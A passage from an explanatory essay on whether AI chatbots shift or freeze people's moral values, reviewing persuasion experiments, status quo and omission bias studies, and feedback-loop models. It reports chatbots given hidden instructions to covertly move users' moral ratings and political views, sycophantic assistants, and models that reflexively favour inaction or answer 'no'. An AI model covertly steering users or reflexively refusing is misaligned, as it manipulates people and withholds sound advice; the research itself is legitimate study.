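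In the first two tasks, people's values follow their historical course whatever the AI does. In the co-evolution task, the researchers trained the stand-in for people partly on the next century's answers and partly on the AI's answers, so that a backward-looking AI could hold people back.

The tests compared retraining the AI each century on people's current preferences with training it on preferences forecast from past trends. Forecasting brought little benefit. The best prediction score came from a method that made no forecasts, and in the co-evolution task the best forecasting method scored 38.96, against 38.65 for the best method without forecasts. The tests used small models from 2024, and Qiu and colleagues called the results exploratory.

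The stand-ins for past people were also unconvincing. When the researchers asked the larger 13th-century model how God and the king are related, it replied that "in many monarchies" people consider the king to be appointed by God. Few subjects of a medieval king would have described it this way, though a modern textbook would. The cleaning process may have contributed, because it used an AI model to put old texts into modern English. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their models had limited ability to reflect historical trends and that nearly all the text was in English.

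Extending a trend also cannot produce a new moral idea. Sexual harassment had no common name before the 1970s, and naming it changed what people could object to at work. A method that only strengthens or weakens existing attitudes would not have produced the term. Qiu and colleagues suggest that AI might instead help with moral philosophy, where new concepts can emerge from reasoning.

### Later work on the problem

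Later research has focused more on the danger than on this remedy. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) examines how AI and its users can reinforce each other's beliefs. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), from Google DeepMind, presents a mathematical model of people who each have a personal AI assistant.

In the DeepMind model, circumstances keep changing, and people's values gradually adjust to suit them. The assistant keeps its own estimate of its user's values, based on the past, and its influence pulls the user back towards that estimate. If circumstances change at a steady speed *v*, the user's values trail behind by

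lag = (*v* / *w*) × (1 + *α* / *λ*)

Here *w* is how quickly people adapt to circumstances, *α* is how strongly the assistant pulls them back, and *λ* is how quickly it updates its estimate. With the model's default settings (*w* = 0.05, *α* = 0.1 and *λ* = 0.1), people's values trail circumstances by 40 time steps, compared with 20 without the assistant's influence. An assistant that learns faster adds less delay. If institutions also adjust to what people value, they are delayed too, and society as a whole changes more slowly.

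The formula shows how an obliging assistant could slow change without anyone intending it, but it doesn't show that real assistants do so. It also assumes that changing circumstances always point in the right direction. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot distinguish helpful change from harmful change, such as the erosion of human rights protections. In a society sliding towards persecution, an assistant that held people to their earlier values would do good. This argument resembles those of Burke and Devlin.

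Tomašev and colleagues call this slowing of change value lock-in, but it is much milder than what Finnveden and colleagues describe. Permanent lock-in requires an institution that nobody can remove and AI that can replace people in running and defending a state, though Finnveden and colleagues think AI that fell short of humans in some areas might be enough. Even a very capable chatbot meets only some of these conditions in a country with elections, competing products and a free press. It could still delay change, and a 30-year delay is long enough to affect a whole generation. But people can recover from a delay, so the case for strict rules on today's chatbots is weaker than the talk of trillions of years suggests.

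### Is moral progress real?

All these proposals assume that moral change can be an improvement. A sceptic can reply that apparent progress may be an illusion, as with Hanson's cultural drift. People judge the past by their own values, so earlier centuries will seem better the more their values resemble today's.

The historical record may add to the illusion, because the winners of moral conflicts write the textbooks. ProgressGym's collection has a similar bias. Few women or poor people in the 13th century could write, so a model trained on that century's texts learns mainly from clergy, officials and scholars.

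The best reply is to look at particular changes rather than history as a whole. Abolition can be judged an improvement without relying on later standards, because enslaved people objected to slavery while it existed and its defenders relied on false claims about enslaved people's abilities. In a 2014 lecture on Britain's abolition of slavery, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued that powerful people's moral beliefs tend to be biased in their own favour when those with less power cannot challenge them. A change that comes from listening to the people harmed and correcting false beliefs about them is supported by more than the fact that it prevailed.

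Kenward and Sinclair offer an even more modest test. They count a change in values as progress if it leads people to act in ways that substantially reduce the risk of catastrophic suffering, without a corresponding increase in human rights violations. Someone who doubts most sweeping accounts of moral progress could still accept this test. It works for their main example, climate change, but it does not help decide whether a daughter should let her parents choose her husband. They do not claim that it covers every kind of progress.

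I think the sceptic is wrong about abolition but right to distrust general trends. ProgressGym describes its approach as neutral about the direction of moral progress, yet two of its three tasks reward an AI for matching the values of later centuries, so the scoring treats later values as better. In the early 20th century, support for eugenics grew among educated reformers in many countries. A model that extended that trend would have recommended more forced sterilisation, and for a few decades its forecasts would have looked accurate.

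Allowing moral change therefore requires some way to decide which changes are improvements. Engineers lack a mandate to decide, historical trends can be for the worse, and majorities once accepted slavery. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) recommends a method from moral philosophy for revising a model's guiding principles and making that process more legitimate. In this method, people adjust their principles, their judgments about particular cases and their background theories until they fit together. This would force developers to give reasons and notice contradictions. But a devout family and a secular company could both apply the method carefully and reach different answers about marriage, so it does not settle whose answer should guide the model.

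### Not blocking change and helping it along

These difficulties affect the openness view only if it asks AI to improve people's morals. Its more modest claim is that AI should not block moral change. That requires no theory of progress, only that some present values may be wrong and that criticism sometimes reveals which ones.

A chatbot that met this standard would make a serious case for an unpopular moral view when asked, and its developer would keep its specification open to criticism and revision. A law could meet the standard if it gave citizens a regular way to challenge the values it protects. China's rule meets it poorly, because it restricts criticism of the political system that would have to approve any change. The standard also protects changes that reformers dislike. In a secular city, for example, the unpopular view may be that a young woman should marry the person her parents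 favour.

A personal assistant that remembers its user may base its advice on values that later change. Suppose the young woman's assistant has learned from years of messages that she usually puts her parents first. Advice based on that record will tend to favour the marriage, but either working abroad or marrying could change what she values. Tomašev and colleagues draw on the philosopher L. A. Paul, who argued in 2014 that some experiences transform people in ways they cannot foresee. The assistant could mention that her past choices are only a partial guide and let her decide how much weight to give them.

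If Kenward and Sinclair are right, a chatbot that only reflects prevailing opinion will slow moral change, so developers cannot meet even the modest standard by doing nothing. To meet it, a chatbot might have to mention serious minority views unprompted. That would be hard to reconcile with a strict rule against steering, especially if the chatbot mentioned only the views its developer hoped would spread.

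There is much weaker support for the more ambitious claim that AI should help bring about moral progress, for example by nudging people towards the values a model expects them to hold later. Nobody has shown that a model can forecast moral change well, let alone tell good change from bad. A company that nudged people this way would also violate both the preservation view and the neutrality view, and Mill's argument would count against it, since the company could be wrong too.

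A milder form of help avoids most of these problems. When people ask, a chatbot can help them examine their own moral beliefs by looking for contradictions, finding the best objections and describing how others have lived. A devout user could ask for this as easily as a sceptic, and might end up with a firmer faith.

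## Whether conversations with AI change people's values

All three views assume that a chatbot can change its users' values. If it could not, neither a company's slant on marriage nor a law requiring chatbots to promote marriage would matter much. Psychologists had reasons to expect a weak effect. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) note that people often distrust algorithms, especially on moral questions, and that arguments without emotional force seldom change moral positions. Their experiments are among the first to test directly whether chatbots can change users' values.

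### Following rules or weighing consequences

Lyu and colleagues built two chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One reasoned from deontology, the theory that acting morally means following certain rules, even when breaking them would do more good. The other reasoned from utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall.

In the first study, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas on their own. A week later, each person discussed all 20 with one of the chatbots, assigned at random, and judged each dilemma again after discussing it. Two weeks after that, they judged the same dilemmas again without help.

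A simple count of their answers would be hard to interpret. Someone who approves of killing one person to save several may care about the number of lives saved, or may just have few qualms about killing. Lyu and colleagues therefore used process dissociation, a method that the psychologists Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski applied to moral dilemmas in 2013. In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act brings a greater benefit, so the two theories disagree. In the other ten, a similar act brings too little benefit to justify the harm, so both theories reject it. Two scores follow from the answers:

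*U* = *A* − *C*

*D* = *C* / (1 − *U*)

Here *A* is the share of harmful acts a person rejects when the theories agree, and *C* is the share they reject when the theories conflict. The utilitarian score *U* measures how much the consequences change the person's answers. The deontological score *D* measures how often they reject harm when consequences do not decide the matter. Someone who rejects nine out of ten acts when the theories agree and six out of ten when they conflict has a *U* of 0.3 and a *D* of about 0.86. If a chatbot persuaded them to accept three more of the harms that do more good overall, *U* would double to 0.6, but *D* would fall only to 0.75.

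Immediately after the conversations, the two groups differed by *d* = 0.90 on the deontological score and *d* = 0.98 on the utilitarian score, where *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. At 0.90, the average person in one group scores higher than about 82% of the other group. Two weeks later, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73. Each chatbot raised only the score that matched its theory. Judging by the group averages, people kept between 70% and 80% of their initial gain.

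Both groups took the same tests, so practice cannot explain the gap between them, even though this study had no group without a chatbot. Repeating the dilemmas is a bigger problem, because participants who remembered their conclusion about a case could give the same answer two weeks later without having changed any general principle. New dilemmas at the last session would have shown whether the new way of thinking carried over to other cases.

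The second study, with 274 Americans, added a control group that judged the dilemmas alone. Compared with this group, people who used the deontological chatbot scored higher on deontology (*d* = 0.77) and lower on utilitarianism (*d* = −0.75). Those who used the utilitarian chatbot scored higher on utilitarianism (*d* = 0.67). Everyone then rated 11 new policies that their local government was supposedly considering, including abortion freedom, assisted dying, the death penalty, a ban on most private gun ownership and wider state surveillance. The chatbots had not tried to persuade anyone about these policies.

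The deontological chatbot raised people's deontological scores, which reduced their agreement with 10 of the 11 policies and their willingness to vote for all 11. The largest effect, on abortion freedom, was about half a point on a seven-point scale. The utilitarian chatbot had no significant effect of this kind on any policy.

Lyu and colleagues suggest that the pattern reflects status quo bias, because people who worry more about breaking a moral rule may prefer to leave the law alone. A shift to the left or right does not explain it, since liberals would welcome some of the policies and conservatives others. If status quo bias is the explanation, a chatbot that reasons from fixed rules could make reforms less popular without discussing them. But the policy result is much less secure than the result on the dilemmas, because it rests on indirect estimates. These combine the chatbot's effect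 on the deontological score with the link between that score and people's policy opinions. Such an estimate can be statistically significant even when two groups support a policy equally on average. The link may also reflect something the chatbot did not change, such as religion.

### Ratings pushed towards the middle

Everyday judgments may be closer to what people ask chatbots about than dilemmas over killing. For *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young people in Hong Kong to rate eight everyday wrongs from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). These included a father requiring his son to become an airline pilot like him and a manager promoting a relative who does the job badly.

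After each rating, the participant talked with a chatbot for five minutes. For four of the cases, the chatbot discussed the case and followed a hidden instruction to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5. For the other four, it chatted about a neutral subject, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Participants rated each case again straight after the conversation, and 47 of them did so again about two weeks later. These are the average ratings of the 26 people whom the chatbot had pushed in both directions and who completed the follow-up:

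| What the conversation did | First rating | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for a stricter judgment | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Argued for a more lenient judgment | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Covered a neutral subject | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

Regression to the mean could also produce figures that look like lasting persuasion. A first rating of 8 partly reflects chance, such as a passing mood or a hasty reading of the case. Chance is unlikely to produce the same extreme twice, so very high ratings tend to fall on a second attempt and very low ones tend to rise, even if nobody tries to change them. The chatbot always pushed ratings in the direction they would have drifted anyway. The steady average for the neutral conversations does not rule this out, because it combines high and low ratings, whose movements can cancel out.

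Teng and colleagues answer this objection by splitting the neutral cases into those participants first rated above 5 and those they first rated below 5. Ratings did not change significantly in either group of cases during the session, but the ratings the chatbot targeted moved in both directions. This is good evidence of an immediate effect.

The evidence that the persuasion lasted is weaker. Between the session and the follow-up, the high ratings in the neutral cases fell, while those the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that persuasion lasted, but it also means the high ratings in the neutral cases had begun to catch up. A better test would compare how much the two sets of high ratings changed from first rating to follow-up, but they do not report this comparison. Their overall index covers the whole period and shows a modest difference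 at two weeks (*d* = 0.41). However, for the targeted cases it counts any move towards the middle as a success, while for the neutral cases it lets rises and falls cancel out. Regression to the mean would therefore inflate the difference.

Thinking longer about the cases could also explain part of the immediate effect. Someone who spends five minutes discussing the father and the pilot may moderate an extreme first judgment whatever the chatbot argues, and people in the neutral conversations had no such opportunity to reconsider. If the researchers had chosen the direction of persuasion at random for every rating, they could have separated persuasion from reflection and regression. The effect was also narrow, since participants' views on how much punishment the wrongdoer deserved changed little and inconsistently.

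### Attitudes to social issues

Studies of political and social attitudes are much larger. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), an article on the psychology news site PsyPost, describes two experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, with 2,582 participants in total. In the first, people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in schools, some with an AI writing assistant whose suggestions favoured the tests. Afterwards, people given the assistant held opinions nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than people who had written alone. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect.

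The second experiment covered the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers had recorded participants' opinions weeks earlier, so they could measure how much each person's views changed. Warning people about the bias beforehand did not reduce the shift, and neither did telling them immediately afterwards. Most participants considered the suggestions reasonable and balanced. *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, in Science News, quotes Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, describing this as "the subtlest of manipulations".

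The experiments measured only short-term effects. They extend the finding in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) that a slanted writing assistant shifted people's opinions on whether social media is good for society.

Open persuasion can move people further. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. They told the models to persuade people in conversations that typically lasted about nine minutes, and measured agreement on a 100-point scale. The most persuasive model they compared, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved opinions by almost 12 points on average. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the initial effect remained.

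However, people can change their opinion about a policy without changing their values. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models persuaded best when told to supply facts and evidence. Moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own moral values, did worse than a plain instruction to be persuasive. People may therefore have changed their beliefs about what a policy would do while judging it by the same values. Some of those new beliefs may rest on bad information, because the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

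### Eight weeks with a slanted assistant

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the subject. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when users choose most of their own topics. The study recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use a specially built assistant. After four weeks of normal use, the researchers secretly instructed some participants' assistants to argue against the participant's opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other participants kept the unmodified assistant, and at the end some of them had a single conversation openly meant to change their minds.

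Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation. These effects are equivalent to shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively, in a yes-or-no vote on a monthly payment of $1,500. The upper end of the margin of error for the hidden persuasion was only 0.07 standard deviations.

One reason for the small effect is that the subject rarely came up. About 40% of the people with the slanted assistant never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Rarity was not the only reason, because people whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings received over twice as many persuasive messages as those with the fewest, yet were no more persuaded. The messages were also short, with a median of 54 words per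 conversation about basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

Users also rated the assistant with the hidden slant as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it, so a company that tried this might lose customers.

This is the best evidence against the fear that a company could quietly change its users' views on a subject they seldom raise. The evidence is less reassuring about family and work, because users do bring these up. On the researchers' platform, everyday questions about money and work made up 4.5% of conversations, while abortion made up 0.04%. A woman who asks whether to accept a marriage also gives the chatbot a reason to discuss it at length.

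Velez and colleagues ran a smaller test that comes closer to her situation. Before the main experiment, they paid participants to discuss social media with an assistant that either gave a balanced account or subtly favoured social media. The slanted version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101 remained three weeks later. A hidden slant can therefore have a lasting effect when people are discussing the subject. But the researchers chose that slant deliberately, and an ordinary assistant's unintended preferences might be weaker or less consistent.

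### Commitments to family and faith

Answering a dilemma in an experiment has no consequences for the participant or anyone else. A commitment to a family or a religion involves other people, who notice when it weakens and may argue back. Habits such as eating together or weekly worship also support it, so a conversation that changes someone's view of a dilemma for two weeks may have little effect on their faith. But a chatbot can affect someone's life without changing their values. One conversation could tip the young woman's decision for or against the job abroad, even though she cared about her parents as much as before.

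No published experiment appears to test whether months of conversation with an ordinary AI assistant change people's religious beliefs or their sense of what they owe their families. Research on personal advice comes closest, but it mostly measures whom people want to confide in.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a study, conducted with OpenAI, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal matters, non-personal matters or anything they liked. Among those assigned personal topics, the share who would choose AI for discussing personal issues rose from about 32% to 43%, and the share who would choose a person fell from about 83% to 72% (participants could choose both). Those free to discuss anything, which is closest to ordinary use, also moved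 towards AI, while those assigned non-personal topics hardly changed. The study had no group without AI and relied on what people said they would do, but the random assignment makes it likely that the personal conversations caused the difference between the groups.

In many places, family norms govern whom people consult. If the young woman's parents expect her to bring questions about marriage to them or to a cleric, a growing preference for asking a chatbot changes that norm, regardless of what the chatbot answers.

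How a chatbot responds also matters. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss personal problems with AI every other day for three weeks, in a study with 1,364 participants. Some used a sycophantic chatbot, which affirmed whatever they thought, and others used a neutral one. After three weeks, the first group was less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 on a seven-point scale, against 5.70) and had a weaker preference for asking friends and family for advice rather than the chatbot. They did not spend less time with other people. In a separate test with 1,099 people, one sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's side less. These results suggest that flattery can change what people expect of their relationships within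 weeks, but do not show that it makes people value their families less.

A chatbot that knows little about its users may influence them almost as much as one that knows a lot, although much of the blame for AI's influence has fallen on personalisation, or adapting an assistant to its user. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) gave 992 people relationship advice from chatbots over five days. Some chatbots had a memory of earlier conversations or a profile of the user, and others had neither. Repeated use affected how competent and useful people found the AI, and how close they felt to it, more than personalisation did. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, personalising the arguments added less than one point to their effect.

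Evidence over longer periods is weaker still. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, for about a year and linked lasting AI companionship to less contact with people and lower well-being. But it did not measure values, and only 439 of the original 1,182 participants completed the second survey. The researchers also did not assign anyone to use a companion, so they cannot rule out that people who were already withdrawing from others used their companions more.

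The evidence on religion comes mainly from people's own accounts. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions in which some users treated a chatbot as a logical authority for judging religious doctrines. One wrote that the conversation seemed to confirm their own conclusions, but that AI could easily reinforce strong theological claims without grounding them in religious authority. Others thought that chatbots reflect what users already prefer, while a religious tradition can challenge those preferences. These posts show that people test their faith against chatbots, but not how often this changes their beliefs or in which direction.

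### Findings that would move each view

The most useful evidence for the preservation view would come from a long trial of ordinary assistants. Researchers could give some devout people an assistant for a year and compare them with similar people who had none. If the first group became less attached to worship or family duty, although nobody had told the assistant to persuade them, the trial would supply the evidence now missing from the argument from speed and scale. How objectionable the change was would still depend on how it came about. If a large trial found no change, a bar on AI-led change would protect people from very little. A duty to promote traditional values would also be hard to defend, because there would be no reason to expect the promotion to work.

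The most useful test of the neutrality view would compare balanced answers, slanted answers and no answers. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) covers a small part of this comparison. After talking to a balanced chatbot, 31% of participants changed their opinion, compared with 33% after one that agreed with them and 59% after one that opposed them. The study had only 83 participants, and all of them used a chatbot, so some might have changed their minds without one. If a larger study found that balanced answers consistently moved people in one direction, supporters of neutrality could still defend their rule as a limit on companies' power, but not as neutral in effect. If only slanted answers moved people, a rule against steering would achieve most of what its supporters want.

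Supporters of openness need to know whether assistants make people less willing to change their minds. Ibrahim and colleagues found that three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot did not affect intellectual humility, the readiness to accept that one may be wrong. This is slight evidence against the worry that agreeable assistants make people less open-minded, though three weeks is a short time. The policy study by Lyu and colleagues supports the worry, but a simple change would make it a better test. Researchers could describe the same policies to some participants as new proposals and to others as existing laws. If the deontological chatbot reduced support for the proposals but increased support for keeping the laws, it would be making people resist change in general. Supporters of openness would then have direct evidence for their main fear, even without any feedback loop between AI and a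 whole population.

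## Whether AI systems hold existing values in place

Chatbots could also keep values as they are. A chatbot could favour whatever is already in place when it answers a question. Over several years, AI systems could also learn beliefs from people, repeat those beliefs to them and learn them again from what people write next. Neither process would require the permanent AI-run institution that Finnveden and colleagues imagine. A bias towards the status quo in single answers would hold back each new proposal by roughly the same amount, whereas a feedback loop could enlarge a majority with every round. The evidence for the bias is fairly strong, at least on questions of policy, but much weaker for the feedback loop.

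### A lean towards existing plans

Status quo bias is one reason an adviser might resist change. Another is omission bias, which treats harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by failing to act. *CogBias* (2026) notes that psychologists separated the two experimentally in the early 1990s. The two biases can favour opposite choices. If a law will lapse unless parliament renews it, status quo bias favours renewing it and omission bias favours letting it lapse.

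*Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice*, by Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović (Environmental Research Communications, 2026), reports tests of chatbots for status quo bias. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes one pair of the prompts used. A political staffer asks whether wind turbines should stop turning while birds migrate, which would reduce the emissions they save by 1%. The chatbot advises against stopping them, but if the stoppage is already policy and the staffer asks about ending it, the chatbot advises keeping it.

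The researchers wrote 24 such dilemmas by combining four topics (animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedoms and equality) with three user roles and two phrasings. They varied the size of the trade-off in each dilemma from 1 to 100 percent in whole-number steps, and presented each version once as a new plan and once as an existing one. That made 4,800 prompts for each of six chatbots, or 28,800 responses in all.

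The chatbots advised going ahead about 70% of the time when the plan already existed and about 34% when it was new. An adviser who looked only at the trade-off would have recommended going ahead equally often in both cases. Differences between chatbots accounted for 6.2% of the variation, and two newer models from 2026 showed the same pattern, so a user could not avoid this preference for existing plans by switching to another chatbot.

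The results were weaker outside policy. Advice on recipes and home heating showed no strong sign of the bias. The University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) reports that chatbots recommended electric cars more often to users in Norway than to users in Canada, but in both countries less often than people were already buying them. The chatbots lagged behind the status quo, perhaps because they had learned from older text. A chatbot with the same lag on marriage customs would describe a weakening norm as stronger than it now is.

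A preference for existing plans can be reasonable. An existing policy has usually had some scrutiny, people have made plans around it, and repealing it takes effort. Chesterton's fence rests on similar considerations. Models may be taking these into account, because *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) reports that several status quo and default effects were small when the prompt made clear that the labels were random and switching was free. Wynes also thinks this preference could be very good for matters such as proven medical advice. But nothing in the turbine dilemma suggests that repeal would be difficult or disruptive enough to reverse the answer, and problems that nobody mentioned seem unlikely to explain a gap of 36 percentage points.

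People have the same bias. In an experiment reported in *Status Quo Bias Impedes Active Travel Policy* (2023), a nationally representative sample rated a town layout that favoured walking and cycling over driving. Those told the layout was planned rated it lower than those told it already existed, a difference larger than the effect of being a cyclist or a regular driver. The two studies asked different questions, so they do not show whether the bias is stronger in chatbots than in people.

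### A preference for doing nothing

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) directly compares omission bias in language models and people. Four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) and a representative sample of 285 Americans responded to the same 22 dilemmas. In the moral dilemmas, which set costs and benefits against moral rules, the models endorsed inaction more often than the people did.

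The other dilemmas set self-interest against the common good. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time on average when it only required carrying on as before.

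Cheung and colleagues repeated the comparison with 474 people and then, using everyday disputes adapted from Reddit, with another 491. They again found the preference for inaction. The models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, so rephrasing a dilemma could reverse their advice. In the Reddit cases, the gap between the two wordings was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 for the models.

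These biases probably come from developers' ideas of good chatbot behaviour, rather than from a caution that people already have and that models absorbed from human writing, so developers can change them. Cheung and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1 and found strong biases in the one trained to be a chatbot but not in the one that had only been through pretraining. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that a version trained on data from psychology experiments did not show them either.

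Later tests suggest that it has already changed in some models. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses 218 pairs of scenarios in which doing nothing leads to opposite results. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer and is with a friend who knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend will kill the deer only if the driver says so. In the second, the friend will kill it unless the driver objects. An adviser who says "no" both to ordering the killing and to stopping it has no consistent view about the deer and just prefers not to intervene.

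The share of such double refusals ranged from 55% for the smaller of two Gemma models to 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. In all three model families where Lee and colleagues compared a smaller model with a larger one, the larger one gave double refusals less often; for Llama the share fell from 49% to 11%. These figures overstate how common the problem is, because they kept only scenarios on which different moral theories disagreed. Gemini more often erred the other way, recommending intervention both times in 23% of the pairs.

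The tendency to say "no" may also have less to do with morality than it first seemed. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) ran 1.35 million trials on ten recent models and traced the largest biases of this kind almost entirely to the answer word and the order of the options. Several of the newest models also had a subtler bias toward one verdict, which rewording the question did not reveal.

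Even a strong lean towards the status quo would not reliably protect tradition, because it protects whatever arrangement the user describes as existing. If the young woman writes that her parents have already agreed the match and asks whether to call it off, the lean favours the marriage. If she writes from her new flat abroad and asks whether to go home and marry, it favours the job. Similarly, a reform would face the same resistance before it passed as its opponents would face afterwards. Supporters of the openness view have reason to object to the resistance to new reforms, and preservationists who want to restore an older norm have reason to object to the resistance to undoing them.

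### When a majority grows

In a feedback loop, by contrast, people's beliefs would affect the next model, and the views expressed in its output would affect people again. The loop can occur even if no AI-written text enters the training data. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) points out that it can run through human behaviour, which models have partly shaped before anyone records it as human data.

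A small calculation shows what such a loop needs in order to entrench a view. The numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose a share *p* of people think parents should help to choose a daughter's husband, and a model voices that view in a share *m* of its conversations on the subject. In each round, which might be the time between one version of the model and the next, the share changes to

*p*′ = 0.9*p* + 0.1*m*

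If the model voices the view exactly as often as people hold it, then *m* = *p* and nothing moves. The loop exists, but the majority stays the same size. Now suppose the model exaggerates the majority according to the formula

*m* = *p*³ / (*p*³ + (1 − *p*)³)

When 60% of people hold the view, the model expresses it 77% of the time, and after one round 61.7% of people hold it. The next version learns from this larger majority and exaggerates it too. The table also includes a model that always expresses each side half the time (*m* = 0.5) and one that expresses the view 30% of the time, whatever people think.

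| Round | Model mirrors people | Model exaggerates the majority | Model gives equal time | Model has its own position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 60% | 62% | 59% | 57% |
| 5 | 60% | 70% | 56% | 48% |
| 10 | 60% | 81% | 53% | 40% |
| 20 | 60% | 93% | 51% | 34% |

In this calculation, a majority grows only if its view makes up a larger share of the model's output than of people's opinions. A model that gives opposing views equal time slowly shrinks the majority, which a supporter of the neutrality view might not expect. One-tenth is probably too high an estimate of the model's influence, since Velez and colleagues found that eight weeks of hidden persuasion hardly changed opinions. A smaller figure would slow the changes without reversing them.

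In practice, AI systems are quite likely to exaggerate majority preferences. If developers reward a model for giving the answer most raters prefer, it can learn to give an answer that 60% of raters prefer nearly 100% of the time. In experiments cited in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), Glickman and Sharot found that interaction between people and AI can amplify small initial biases.

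The calculation counts how many people hold a view, so it misses another way diversity can shrink. Suppose opinions lie along a scale and the model gives everyone the accurate average. If each person moves a tenth of the way towards it every round, the average stays the same, but the differences between people roughly halve in seven rounds. The unusual opinions from which moral change often starts become milder, even though no majority has grown.

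### The formal model in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu and colleagues examine a loop that exaggerates people's certainty. Their model has one AI and a number of people, *N* participants in all, who are trying to estimate the same unknown quantity:

1. Everyone regularly receives new evidence, which is accurate on average but contains random error.
2. The AI combines its own evidence with everyone's current beliefs, giving each person's belief a weight of *λ*₁.
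3. Each person combines their own evidence with the AI's belief, giving it a weight of *λ*₂.
4. People treat the AI's belief as independent evidence, although it already includes their own. They therefore count some evidence twice, the AI learns the result, and the double counting continues.

A weight of 1 means trusting a belief as much as its holder does, and a weight of 0.1 means treating it as one-tenth as reliable. The outcome depends on whether

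(*N* − 1) × *λ*₁ × *λ*₂ > 1

The left-hand side is the factor by which borrowed confidence grows on each round trip between the AI and the people. Everyone eventually reaches the truth if this factor is 1 or less. If it is more than 1, borrowed confidence multiplies with each trip, while the weight of real evidence only grows steadily. Chance errors from the early rounds then outweigh everything people learn later, and the group becomes certain of a false answer. With 100 people and one AI, weights just above 0.1 are enough to push the factor above 1.

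The AI in this model passes on what people believe without favouring the majority. The damage comes from treating a repeated belief as new evidence for it. A feedback loop can therefore entrench a belief by overstating either how many people hold it or how much evidence supports it.

The condition is easier to meet in the model than in reality. With fixed weights, any large enough population would cross the threshold, but Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each contributor less as a group grows. In the human-AI version of the model, people never talk to one another, check facts or realise that the AI is repeating what they told it.

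The model also assumes that a correct answer exists and that evidence favours it, but no measurement could settle what a daughter owes her parents. The model applies better to factual beliefs that support a norm, such as whether arranged marriages last or what the neighbours would think of a refusal. Beliefs about what others think are part of what makes something a social norm, and they can be wrong, as when the landlords misjudged one another's views on unmarried tenants. If a chatbot learned and repeated such a misjudgment, each landlord would seem to have independent confirmation of it.

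### Simulated believers

Qiu and colleagues then tested the idea in ordinary language. They had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano play 100 people whose opinions on four topics, including population decline and the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, came from a Reddit debating forum. The same model played an authority that the others believed to be an expert. In each round, the authority read all the opinions and issued a combined statement, and the simulated people revised their opinions according to how much the researchers had told them to trust the authority.

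Opinions converged on all four topics. On Ginsburg, they began in two opposed camps, averaging near the middle of a 0-to-1 scale, and after 200 rounds they had gathered around 0.9. Opinions on the other topics also ended near one extreme or the other, and the result held across eight runs.

Averaging alone would have left the Ginsburg group near the middle, so something else pushed it outwards. The authority may have exaggerated whichever side was slightly ahead, but GPT-4.1 Nano may equally have been biased for or against Ginsburg. The simulation does not show which explanation is right, and only the first would be a case of entrenching what people already believed. The simulated people also received no new evidence from outside.

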